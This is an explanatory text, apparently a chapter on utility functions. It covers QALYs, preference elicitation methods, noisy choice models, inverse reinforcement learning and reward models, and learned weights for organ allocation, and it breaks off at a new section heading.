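The most developed multi-attribute utility function is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. It multiplies years of life by a weight for quality of life, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs. Health economists use QALYs to compare very different treatments. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the example of hepatitis treatment and a measles vaccine programme in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*.

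Joseph Pliskin, Donald Shepard and Milton Weinstein worked out in 1980 when this multiplication represents a person's preferences. Let Q be a state of health that stays constant until death, and T the number of years in it. Assume the person satisfies the axioms of expected utility and that Q and T are utility independent of each other. Then the two-attribute formula applies:

U = k_Q·u_Q + k_T·u_T + (1 − k_Q − k_T)·u_Q·u_T

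If a person lives for zero more years, the quality of those years can't matter. At T = 0, u_T is 0 and only k_Q·u_Q remains, so this term must be the same for every state of health. That is possible only if k_Q is 0. What is left is

U = u_T·(k_T + (1 − k_T)·u_Q)

The utility function is V(T)·W(Q), a function of years multiplied by a function of quality. A plain sum of the two cannot represent the preferences of anyone who cares about quality at all.

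The next condition is constant proportional trade-off. If ten years with back pain are as good as seven healthy years, then twenty years with back pain must be as good as fourteen healthy years. V must then be a power of T, so U = Tʳ·W(Q), where r represents the person's attitude to risk. The last condition is risk neutrality about years of life, so the person must, for example, be indifferent between ten more years for certain and a coin flip between twenty years and immediate death. Then r is 1, and the utility is T·W(Q).

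Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, found a shorter proof. If someone is risk neutral about years of life in every state of health, her utility for each state is a straight line in the number of years, T. These lines all meet at T = 0, where the state of health makes no difference, and setting utility to zero there makes it T times a weight for the state of health. Risk neutrality therefore implies the other two conditions. They concluded that anyone attacking or defending QALYs should concentrate on risk neutrality.

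### Standard gamble and time trade-off

The standard gamble is one of two classic ways to find W(Q). A person chooses between ten years with back pain for certain and a treatment that gives ten healthy years with probability p and immediate death otherwise. The researcher varies p until the person is indifferent, and that p is the weight. This has the same form as the Bangkok question in the holiday example, with full health and death in place of Cardiff and Amsterdam.

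In the time trade-off, the person chooses between ten years with back pain and a shorter time in full health, with no chance involved. If the person finds seven healthy years just as good, the weight for back pain is 7/10.

The two methods should agree only for someone who is risk neutral about years. Suppose r is 0.5 and W is 0.8 for back pain. The standard gamble gives a weight of 0.8. In the time trade-off, 10 years with back pain have a utility of √10 × 0.8, which equals √6.4. They are therefore equivalent to 6.4 healthy years, which gives a weight of 0.64.

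Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, asked 99 students in Rotterdam to value three health states with both methods. The students imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live. The analysis excluded two students who would not give up any years. The average weights for the mildest state were 0.67 by time trade-off and 0.75 by standard gamble. For the worst state, which included severe pain, they were 0.39 and 0.52.

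This difference can reverse a decision. Curing someone in the worst state for ten years gains 6.1 QALYs by the time trade-off but 4.8 by the standard gamble. A programme that gives another patient 5.5 extra healthy years would therefore rank below the cure by the time trade-off and above it by the standard gamble.

Lipman and colleagues suspected that the gap arose because people don't follow expected utility. They measured how each student departed from it, using prospect theory, a model in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point, dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and distort probabilities. After they corrected for this, the weights for the mildest state were 0.49 and 0.51, and the differences between the methods were no longer statistically significant for any of the three states. But when they fitted standard curves to the students' answers instead of using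 the raw measurements, the gap remained. The corrected weights also look too low, since the official Dutch weight for the mildest state, which involves only slight trouble with walking and daily activities, is 0.876. Twenty-nine students valued one state below another that was worse in some respects and better in none. These results make it hard to treat the method as more than a first test, which is how Lipman and colleagues present it.

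### Do people meet the conditions?

Bleichrodt and Johannesson, in *The Validity of QALYs*, tested two of the three conditions on 80 students in Stockholm and 92 in Rotterdam, using two states of back pain and rheumatism. To test constant proportional trade-off, they had each student value the same state over 10 years and over 30. If the condition holds, the student gives up the same fraction of years both times. To test utility independence, they checked whether standard gamble weights stayed the same when the number of years changed. Students could also mark a range of answers they found it hard to choose between.

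On average, constant proportional trade-off held. Utility independence failed when Bleichrodt and Johannesson compared answers from the same student, but not when they compared different groups of students. They warned that these groups may have been too small to reveal a difference.

Only 39 of the 172 students exactly met constant proportional trade-off, 23 met utility independence, and 10 met both. Counting answers within a student's range of doubt raises these totals to at most 155, 130 and 118. (The abstract gives the last figure as 88.8%, but 118 of 172 is 69%.) These totals are generous, because less certain students could pass more easily. Still, the students had never thought about such choices, so it would be unfair to treat every small inconsistency as a considered preference.

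The results don't fit well with the claim in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* that utility independence is common and generally easy to detect. Bleichrodt and Pinto got a more favourable result in *The Validity of QALYs under Non-Expected Utility*. They designed tests that remain valid even if people break the axioms of expected utility, and their data supported separating quality from duration. But the data contradicted the assumption that utility is linear in years, since each extra year added less utility than the one before.

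Attema and Brouwer (2010) report in *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO* that evidence on constant proportional trade-off is mixed. Some of the favourable evidence may be an artefact. Dolan and Stalmeier, in *The validity of time trade-off values in calculating QALYs*, point out that people may answer with a rule of thumb, such as always giving up half the years, and so seem to satisfy the condition perfectly. Some states are so bad that people can endure them only for a limited time. Someone who would rather have five years in such a state than ten may still give up half the years in both cases, and her answers would then imply that she prefers ten.

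Risk neutrality is the least well supported of these assumptions. Turner and colleagues report that studies of gambles over survival consistently find departures from it, and Bleichrodt and colleagues concluded that QALYs are at best an approximation, and only where the departures are not too extreme. As a partial fix, they suggest giving distant years less weight before multiplying, which curves the function in the same direction as people's answers.

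Langley, McKenna and colleagues (2020) make a more basic objection in *Measurement, modeling and QALYs*. Many quality weights come from short questionnaires such as the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, daily activities, pain and mood. They argue that these scores only rank states of health, so it is invalid to multiply them by a number of years. This would be decisive if the scores were only ranks, but researchers convert the answers into weights using trade-offs made by members of the public, and a standard gamble yields more than a ranking if the person follows expected utility. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on the same conditions as the rest of the QALY model, and Turner and colleagues count it as a strength of QALYs that these conditions are explicit.

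### What a clinical system would inherit

An AI system that recommends treatments by maximising expected QALYs would make all of these assumptions, and the one about risk would cause problems most often. Suppose surgery gives a patient a 70% chance of 15 healthy years and a 30% chance of dying during the operation, while medicine gives her 10 healthy years for certain. The system recommends surgery because it has the higher expected total, 10.5 QALYs against 10. But if her utility is the square root of her remaining years, surgery has an expected utility of 2.71 and medicine 3.16, so she should refuse the operation.

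Like Ana with the coin flip, she breaks no axiom, but her utility function differs from the machine's. A system that advises individuals could estimate her r by asking a few questions. A health service that buys treatments for thousands might argue that it needs only the average, because gains and losses even out in its budget over many patients, but each patient still faces the operation only once.

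The weights also depend on whose valuations are used. Many agencies use the general public's valuations of health states, and the public tends to rate disability as worse than disabled people do. Turner and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman's observation that paraplegics suffer badly at first and then adapt. If the public gives a state a weight of 0.6, ten extra years for someone in that state count as 6 QALYs, against 10 for someone in full health. The system would put the healthy person first, and more accurate survival predictions wouldn't change that.

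The weights can also cancel out large differences in survival. In a study from England that Turner and colleagues describe, life expectancy at birth was 79.67 years for men and 83.33 for women, a gap of more than three and a half years. After adjustment for quality of life, the figures were almost equal, at 68.21 for men and 68.24 for women.

Adding QALYs across people, like adding any utilities, requires a further judgement. Health economists sum up theirs as "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY", meaning that each one counts the same whoever gets it. Some now give more weight to gains for severely ill people, or track how gains are distributed across social groups. Generalised risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness drops risk neutrality and lets the value of a gain depend on how ill the person was to begin with. Adopting any of these approaches changes the utility function, so the system may recommend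 different treatments for the same patients.

The derivation also assumes that health stays constant until death, whereas real illnesses get better and worse. Analysts usually value each period separately and add up the results, so two years at 0.7 followed by five at 0.9 make 5.9 QALYs. This assumes that the periods are additively independent, as if a patient didn't care whether her good years came before or after her bad ones. Tests of this assumption have given mixed results.

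## How are the weights learned from answers and behaviour?

An analyst can set weights with lottery questions like the one about Bangkok, but people must then name the exact odds at which the options seem equally good to them. Choosing between two options takes less effort, so preference elicitation usually relies on comparisons. Engineers can also infer weights from what people do. Whether the weights come from answers or behaviour, they depend partly on assumptions about how people choose.

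### How a comparison rules out weights

Suppose a health planner cares about years of life gained and waiting time saved, each scored from 0 to 1. If her utility is a weighted sum of the two, with weight w on years of life and 1 − w on waiting time, then w alone determines it. Before she answers any questions, w could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The analyst offers her programme A, which scores 0.8 on years and 0.3 on waiting, and programme B, which scores 0.3 and 0.8. The utility of A is 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) and that of B is 0.3w + 0.8(1 − w), so A is better only if w is above 0.5. She picks A, which rules out every weight below 0.5. The analyst then designs each new question to split the remaining range in half:

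| Programme A (years, waiting) | Programme B (years, waiting) | A is better if w is above | Her choice | Remaining range for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.5 | A | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.75 | B | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.7, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.7 | 0.625 | B | 0.5 to 0.625 |

Ten such questions would narrow the range to a width of about 0.001. With three attributes, the possible weights form a triangle, and each answer rules out the part on one side of a line across it. With more attributes, the possible weights form a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, and each answer cuts off a piece.

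In *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) simulate a person whose true weights on three attributes are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. She first chooses between (0, 0.7, 0.08) and (0.7, 0, 0), and takes the first option because its utility is 0.374 against 0.14. She then chooses between (0, 1, 0) and (0.08, 0.92, 0.7), and takes the second, with a utility of 0.686 against 0.5. The centre of the remaining region of possible weights is then about (0.05, 0.45, 0.50), which is close to the true weight for the second attribute but still a poor estimate for the other two.

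The analyst can ask the same question in different ways, because only the difference between the two options determines where the cut falls. A choice between (3, 2, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 1, 1, 1) gives the same information as a choice between (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Wei and colleagues note that the second pair makes the utilities easier to calculate but may be harder to choose between.

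### Three ways to choose the next question

Cutting-plane methods, which include the polyhedral methods, generalise the halving procedure. A program tracks all the weights that fit the answers so far and finds a central point among them. It then builds two options that would be equally good if the central point were the true weights, so either answer should rule out a large part of the remaining weights. Zilberstein and colleagues use a version that cuts in the direction where the weights are most uncertain.

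Minimax regret is used to find a good decision without having to learn the weights accurately. For each option, the program finds the most utility the person could lose by taking it instead of another option, over all the weights that are still possible. It then recommends the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. Suppose the planner's w lies between 0.5 and 0.625, and she must choose between a programme that scores (0.9, 0.3) and one that scores (0.4, 0.7). The first is better for every w in the range, so its largest possible loss is zero and she doesn't need to answer any more questions.

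A third programme then becomes available, with scores of (0.5, 0.9). At w = 0.5 it is worth 0.7, and the programme she chose is worth 0.6, so keeping her choice could leave her with a regret of 0.1. Zilberstein and colleagues make this objection to using minimax regret for heart transplant policy, where the available policies change over time. Small regret among today's options does not guarantee small regret among later ones, whereas accurate weights still apply when the options change. But for someone who has to choose once from a fixed list, minimax regret avoids questions that could not change the choice.

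Bayesian methods assign a probability to each possible set of weights and revise the probabilities after each answer. Suppose the planner's w is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7. Suppose also that a planner with a w of 0.7 would pick A in some question 90% of the time, while one with a w of 0.4 would pick it 20% of the time. If she picks A, the probability that her w is 0.7 rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If she then picks B when the analyst repeats the question, it falls to 36%, so both weights remain possible.

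These methods require the analyst to supply the starting probabilities and a formula for how often people make mistakes. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that they can also require a lot of computation, and that they generally report how uncertain the weights are but do not guarantee a limit on the error.

### How many questions does it take?

Without some restriction on the utility function, the number of questions needed can become impractically large. Zilberstein and colleagues prove this for utility functions that are only required to be monotone, meaning that improving an attribute never makes an outcome worse. Their proof uses two stakeholders, Alice and Bob, and an even number d of attributes. Each stakeholder has a private list of acceptable combinations of half the attributes, such as "high on attributes 1, 4 and 5" when d is 6. An outcome has a utility of 1 for a stakeholder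 if it achieves a combination on their list, and 0 otherwise. The possible outcomes are restricted so that none achieves more than one combination.

Finding the outcome with the highest total utility requires discovering whether the two lists share a combination. An older theorem in computer science shows that, in the worst case, this takes communication proportional to the number of possible combinations. With 20 attributes there are 184,756 combinations, and the number grows exponentially with d. Each answer to a comparison carries less than two bits of information, so the number of questions must grow exponentially too.

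This is a reason to assume some structure, but not necessarily a weighted sum. The multiplicative formula from the previous section also has only a few constants, and the proof does not apply to it. The bound also describes growth as attributes are added, and with six attributes, as in the heart transplant work, there are only 20 combinations of three.

For weighted sums, Zilberstein and colleagues prove that every method needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of d·log(1/ε) questions, where d is the number of attributes and ε is the largest error allowed in any utility. Each question has three possible replies (the first option, the second, or too close to call), so Q questions produce at most 3^Q different records. The number of sets of weights that differ by more than the allowed error grows like (1/ε)^(d−1). A method can't tell apart two sets that produce the same record, so it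 needs about as many possible records as there are sets. With six attributes and an error of 0.05, (1/ε)^(d−1) is 20⁵, or 3.2 million, and 3^Q exceeds this once Q reaches 14. The figure of 14 questions is only a rough guide because the calculation leaves out a constant.

Methods differ in how close they come to this limit and in what they guarantee beforehand. The last column of the table gives results for six attributes. The results in all but the last row come from simulations by Zilberstein and colleagues, which used 20 random sets of weights for each level of precision and allowed at most 250 questions.

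| Method | Guaranteed growth in questions | With six attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | None | Did not finish within 250 |
| Cutting-plane | None in advance | Up to about 50 |
| Sieving | d²·log²(1/ε)·log(d·log(1/ε)) | Over 100 at high precision |
| Hybrid of cutting-plane and sieving | Same as sieving, plus a fixed number | Fewer than cutting-plane, sieving or minimax regret |
| Attribute-wise binary search | d·log(d/ε) | About the same as the hybrid |
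| Coordinate-wise polyhedral | Roughly d²·log(1/ε) | At most 165 for an error of 0.05, by its formula |

Wei and colleagues developed the coordinate-wise method because the standard polyhedral method works well in practice but has no proof that it converges to the true weights. Its successive cuts can be nearly parallel, so the region of possible weights may get thinner without getting much shorter. Their method finds the smallest ball that encloses the remaining region and makes a round of cuts through its centre, all at right angles to one another. With N attributes there are N − 1 cuts per round, because the last weight follows from the others. Each round multiplies the radius of the ball by at most √(1 − 1/(N − 1)).

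With six attributes, that factor is 0.89 for every five questions, which gives the figure of 165. This is the worst case, and the method should usually need fewer questions. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that committing to a full round of cuts may remove less per question on average.

### What happens when people answer wrongly

Wei and colleagues assume that people never answer wrongly. If someone does, a cut can remove the true weights, and later questions cannot bring them back. Suppose the planner's true w is 0.6 but she misreads the first question and picks B. The analyst concludes that w is below 0.5. Even if all her later answers are correct, they can only push the estimate up towards 0.5. A mistake about two nearly equal options does less harm, because the true weights then lie just beyond the cut.

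Zilberstein and colleagues allow for near-ties by moving each cut back by a margin δ, so that an answer rules out only weights that contradict it by more than δ. Their hybrid method starts with cutting-plane questions, up to 30 in their study, and then switches to sieving, which relies on a geometric fact. If every hypothetical outcome has scores whose squares add up to 1, the outcome a person likes best has scores in the same proportions as her weights, so finding that outcome reveals her weights. For example, someone whose weights are in the ratio 3 to 4 likes (0.6, 0.8) best.

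The sieving program starts with a fine grid of such outcomes, which has millions of points for six attributes. In each round, it draws a random sample, asks the person to sort it by comparing outcomes, and removes every outcome that her answers prove to be no better than the current favourite. On average, a round removes at least half of the remaining candidates. In the hybrid, the cutting-plane answers eliminate many candidates before the sorting begins.

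To test the methods under noise, Zilberstein and colleagues simulated people who compare two utilities after adding a random error of up to ±δ. Attribute-wise binary search, the hybrid's closest rival, lost the most accuracy as δ grew, and the hybrid had 30% less error. With δ at 0.1, the hybrid's error stayed below 0.35 but was still well above the target of 0.05. The simulated people also had weighted-sum utilities and made small, independent errors, so the test doesn't show how the hybrid handles people who lose interest halfway or whose values don't fit a weighted sum. In their study of heart transplant values, real participants needed about 40 questions on average.

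The guarantee on the hybrid's number of questions also assumes error-free answers. When the program removes a candidate by combining several answers, their errors add up. If it combines four answers and each may be off by 0.05, it may discard an outcome that is 0.2 better than the favourite. The program can limit how many answers it combines, but then it removes fewer candidates per round and the guarantee no longer automatically holds.

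### The noisy choice model

Bayesian methods need a formula for how often people choose the worse option. The usual one in AI research, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality, is the noisy choice model:

P(c) ∝ exp(β·E[U(c)])

The probability of choosing option c is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility times β, a number that measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For two options, the probability of choosing the better one is 1/(1 + exp(−β·D)), where D is the difference between their expected utilities. Suppose the options have expected utilities of 0.7 and 0.5. The person chooses at random if β = 0, picks the better option 73% of the time if β = 5, and picks it 98% of the time if β = 20.

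Engineers can also use the formula in reverse to infer utilities from choices. If someone picks one of two options with probability p, then β·D = ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 73% gives β·D ≈ 1, and 88% gives β·D ≈ 2.

Suppose a commuter can walk to work along a road in 8 minutes or through a park in 12, and chooses the park on 73% of days. In another week the park is closed and she has two road routes, of 8 and 10 minutes, and takes the shorter one 73% of the time. Let a be her disutility per minute of walking and b the value of the park. The second choice gives 2βa = 1, so βa = 0.5. The first gives βb − 4βa = 1, so βb = 3. Therefore b/a = 6, so going through the park is worth six extra minutes of walking to her.

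*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that data on choices identify only the product of β and the scale of the utilities. If β were twice as large and both of her utilities half as large, every probability would be the same. A claim that one person chooses more noisily than another therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the scale of their utilities.

One of several arguments for this formula assumes that a person adds a random error to each option's utility and picks the option with the highest total. The errors are independent and follow the same distribution. Suppose there are three or more options, and adding or removing one never changes the relative odds of the others, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Then the errors must follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, which gives the noisy choice formula. With only two options,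 the property doesn't constrain the errors, so comparisons between pairs can fit other formulas equally well.

The property also fails in familiar cases. Suppose someone likes soup and salad equally and orders each half the time. If the restaurant adds a second soup almost identical to the first, the formula gives each dish a third of the orders, so the share of soup rises to two thirds. But she would probably still order salad about half the time.

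### Inverse reinforcement learning and reward models

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. The commuter example is a simple case because no choice affected later ones. In most tasks, an action affects which choices come later, so the program has to work with whole sequences. It starts with a guess at the reward function and calculates the total reward each action would lead to, including later steps. The noisy choice formula, or a variant that also assumes some randomness in later steps, then gives the probability of each action. The program adjusts the reward function to make the actions people took as probable as possible.

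Several reward functions fit even an unlimited amount of such data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lists the changes to a reward function that leave the observed behaviour the same. One of them adds a bonus for entering a place and an equal penalty for leaving it. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a bonus of 5 for entering the park and a penalty of 5 for leaving it cancel out on every walk to work. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that for the noisy choice model, only changes of this kind and one other kind leave behaviour the same.

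The other change shifts reward between the possible results of a single action without changing the average. Suppose a ferry sails on half of all mornings, and the commuter gets a reward of 10 when it sails and 0 when it doesn't. The average is 5, but rewards of 6 and 4 would give the same average, so watching her choices at that pier can't show which rewards are correct. If a new timetable makes the ferry sail on 90% of mornings, the averages become 9 and 5.8, and a system with the wrong reward function may send her another way.

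Skalse and colleagues stress that such ambiguity matters only if the remaining reward functions lead to different results in the intended use. These functions often lead to the same result in the setting where the system learned, but this is less likely when the odds change.

Developers of language models use the noisy choice formula to learn from comparisons. They show people two replies to the same request and record which one they prefer. A neural network called a reward model gives each reply a number, its reward, and training adjusts these rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With β set to 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers a reply with a reward of 2 to one with a reward of 1. The developers then train the language model to write replies with high rewards.

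The problem with the two soups can appear here too. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* cites a 2023 finding that a reward model trained this way systematically misranks replies when the candidates include many near-duplicates of one type of reply.

### Goals or mistakes?

People make many systematic mistakes, but the noisy choice model assumes that mistakes are random. Suppose the commuter wrongly believes that the road takes 12 minutes. She then thinks the park takes no longer, so if she chooses it on 73% of days, βb = 1 and the park is worth two minutes of walking to her. An observer who assumes that she knows the true times would infer from the same choices that it is worth six.

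Could more data settle the matter? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that they could not. They suppose that an observer already knows everything a person would do in every situation. The observer must split this behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is the rule that turns the person's goals into actions, including all her biases and errors. For any reward function whatever, some planner exists that produces the observed behaviour. For example, a chess player's moves, blunders included, fit all of these descriptions:

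- She wants to win and makes typical human errors.
- She wants nothing, and makes these moves whatever her goals are.
- She wants to make exactly these moves, and does so perfectly.
- She wants to lose, and consistently picks moves that defeat her own purpose.

Every description predicts the same moves, so we cannot tell them apart by watching more games. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that if a system has no information about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

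Preferring the simplest description may favour the second and third, which are empty, and it can't distinguish someone who wants to win from someone who wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The second and third need little more than the list of moves. The first needs a goal and an account of human error that together generate the moves, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it will be longer. The fourth is about as long as the first, since it only reverses the goal and the planner.

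This part of the argument is less rigorous than the rest, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible description is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and claim the result only for "reasonable" languages, but nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they err that observation can't supply. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. Work on a single domain usually includes some of them. For instance, Zilberstein and colleagues set up the scales for longer survival and the other attributes so that higher is better, then allow only weights of zero or more. This rules out the person who wants patients to die and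 keeps choosing badly, which no participant's answers could have done. But such an assumption doesn't help determine how large a weight is, as the commuter example shows.

One proposed way to supply the missing assumptions is to list known biases, such as overvaluing the present, and estimate their strength together with the person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the list may miss an important bias. Another proposal is to learn the biases from data, but the chess problem arises again unless something limits what counts as a bias.

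One recommended approach is to use resource-rational models, which assume that people make good use of limited time and attention. Suppose someone walks towards the station and turns into a dead-end street. If we model her as a perfect planner, she must have wanted to be in that street. A resource-rational model allows for the possibility that she wanted to reach the station but did not look far enough ahead, because planning takes effort. It also gives more weight to choices that people make after longer thought.

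Armstrong and Mindermann had doubted this idea. They thought it would be extremely difficult to carry out, and that explaining biases as good adaptations to an ancestral environment would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' version avoids the problem with evolution's goals because it assumes only limits on computation. They also cite systems that infer people's goals from failed plans, which is some evidence that the idea is not so difficult to carry out.

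The reply from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues supplies an assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann asked for, but it does not refute the theorem. They present the assumption as partly normative, because it involves trying to make sense of people as rational, and they say only that it may avoid the problem. In a bounded domain, a designer can also get evidence that behaviour does not provide, for example by asking the commuter how long she thinks the road takes.

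### Comparisons between sure outcomes and attitudes to risk

Suppose the holidaymaker from the first section always picks Cardiff over Bangkok and Bangkok over Amsterdam. Her choices show the order, but Bangkok could have any utility between the other two. Suppose instead that she picks Cardiff over Bangkok 88% of the time and Bangkok over Amsterdam 73% of the time. In the noisy choice model, the gaps in utility are then 2 and 1, so Bangkok lies a third of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

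The lottery question gave Bangkok a different utility, 0.75, because she was indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. A travel program that used the noise-based scale would choose a coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam, worth 0.5, over Bangkok for certain, worth 0.33, but she would choose Bangkok.

Both sets of answers could come from the same person if her reliability differs between pairs. She may find it easy to choose between two places she knows well, but hard when she knows little about either. The noisy choice model usually uses a single β for all her choices, so it attributes every difference in consistency to a difference in utility. Even when it correctly predicts how often she will choose each holiday, it can be wrong about the gambles she would accept.

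Comparisons between sure outcomes with several attributes reveal the planner's trade-offs, but not her attitude to risk. She would give the same answers if her utility were the square root of the weighted sum. Suppose one programme is certain to have a weighted sum of 0.5, while another has an even chance of 0.9 or 0.2. If her utility is the sum, she prefers the gamble, which averages 0.55, but if it is the square root, she prefers the sure programme, with a utility of 0.71 against an average of 0.70. A system that maximises the average of the learned sum therefore assumes that she is neutral about risk in the total score, which none of her answers has tested.

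Adding noise to expected utility can also distort predictions about risk. Suppose Ben's utility for money is the sum itself, while Carla's is 10 times its square root, so that both run from 0 to 100 on sums up to 100 dollars. Each can take 95 dollars or flip a coin that pays 80 or 100. The sure sum beats the coin by 5 units of utility for Ben but by only 2.75 for Carla, because her curve is flatter at high amounts. If β is 0.2 for both, the model predicts that Ben will take the sure money 73% of the time and Carla only 63%, even though Carla is more risk-averse.

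*Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) studies this effect. A reversal is unsurprising if the cautious person's choices are much noisier, so the paper focuses on pairs of utility functions that imply reversals under every admissible assumption about each person's noise.

A designer who needs both scales can ask about lotteries and model the errors separately, as in *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026). Suppose the designer repeatedly offers the holidaymaker a choice between Bangkok and a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam, varying the odds. If she takes the lottery half the time when the chance of Cardiff is 0.75, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. If she takes it 73% of the time when the chance is 0.85, a gap of 0.1 in expected utility corresponds to 1 on the noise scale, so β is 10. The odds at which she is evenly split measure her attitude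 to risk, and how quickly her choices change around that point measures her noise.

Wei and colleagues also use lotteries to learn a curved utility function for a single quantity such as money. They divide the range into segments and treat the rise in utility over each segment as a weight, so that every choice between two lotteries narrows the set of possible curves. Their method again assumes error-free answers, which are hard to expect because its lotteries can have one more prize than there are segments. With five segments, a person would have to compare two lotteries with up to six prizes each.

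## Can a learned utility function decide who gets a donated organ?

Organ allocation looks like a good domain for a utility function. A program can list the patients who could use an organ, and somebody has to choose between them because demand far exceeds supply. In the United States, over 100,000 people are on waiting lists. Researchers have learned such functions by asking people to choose between two patients, and more recently by asking them to choose between the results that two allocation policies would have for everyone on the list.

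### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Many patients who need a kidney have a willing donor who is medically incompatible with them. A kidney exchange lets such pairs trade donors. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other pairs each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can trade with either of the others but not both, so one patient with type B goes without. Exchanges also arrange trades among three or more pairs. Finding the largest possible set of transplants is too hard to do by hand, so the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use software. If several sets are equally large, the software needs a way to choose one. In the American exchange, a committee sets weights that favour certain transplants.

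In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried to learn the weights from the public instead. They recruited 100 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and asked each to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age got 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, health-related behaviour 53 and 5, and general health 44 and 9. Having dependants came fourth, with 18 and 5. The instructions mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

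The researchers kept the top three attributes and gave each two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. This makes eight patient profiles and 28 pairs. Another 289 people chose who should get the kidney in each pair.

Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into weights. It gives each profile a score p, and the probability that people choose profile i over profile j is pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). This is the noisy choice model from the previous section, with p = exp(β·U). The table lists the scores and a second set of weights that the researchers used as a check.

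| Profile | Age | Drinks | Other health | Score | Evenly spaced weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 a month | Healthy | 1 | 1 |
| B | 30 | 1 a month | Cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| C | 30 | 5 a day | Healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| D | 70 | 1 a month | Healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| E | 30 | 5 a day | Cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| F | 70 | 1 a month | Cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.995 |
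| G | 70 | 5 a day | Healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| H | 70 | 5 a day | Cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.993 |

Patient A's score is more than four times patient B's, which in the model means that people choose A over B about 81% of the time. As the researchers point out, it does not mean that saving A is four times as important. Nobody had compared groups of different sizes either, such as two patients like A against three like B. The researchers therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest number of transplants possible, then finds the set of that size with the highest total score.

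They tested the program on a simulated exchange, in which pairs join and leave every day and half of the planned transplants fall through. Over five simulated years, about 62% of patients got a kidney, with or without the scores. Every profile had about the same chance without the scores, but with them, patients like A got a kidney almost twice as often as patients like H.

Nearly all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs got a kidney at about the same high rate as before. Survey respondents could not have known this, because comparing two patients doesn't show which blood types the choice will affect.

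### When the exact weights matter

The researchers then replaced the scores with the evenly spaced weights in the table, which keep the profiles in the same order but make the gaps between them tiny. The results hardly changed, either with these weights or with others that kept the same order.

The gaps between scores can in principle change which patients the program chooses. Suppose it must choose between a set with patients A and H and a set of the same size with B and D. With the original scores, A and H have the higher total, 1.003 to 0.306. With the evenly spaced weights, B and D have the higher total, 1.996 to 1.993. Such conflicts evidently had little effect in the simulation. In the example with one spare type B patient, the choice depends only on which of two people ranks higher.

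This helps anyone who wants to break ties among a few kinds of patient, because people's rankings are easier to learn than exact weights. But it depends on the rule that the number of transplants comes first. Without that rule, two transplants for patients like A would beat three for patients like B under the original scores, by 2 to 0.71 in total. Under the evenly spaced weights, the three transplants would win by almost 3 to 2.

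The finding also depends on having only eight profiles. When patients differ by degrees in many attributes, nobody can rank every possible patient, and the weights determine the ranking. For example, according to Zilberstein and colleagues, the American lung allocation system now prioritizes patients by a composite score, a weighted sum of attributes such as medical urgency, expected benefit from the transplant, and distance from the donor. Changing a weight can therefore change who gets the lung. Officials are considering a similar system for hearts.

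The transplant network sets those weights by asking volunteers which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, matters more when all else is equal. But a weight is meaningful only for a particular range of its attribute, as the planner's example of life-years and waiting time showed. Distance may matter less than blood type if the candidates live within 50 miles of the donor, and more if they live 2,000 miles away. Two volunteers who would agree about every actual patient could give opposite answers because they imagined different distances. Stating the ranges in the question would fix this.

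### One function for people who disagree

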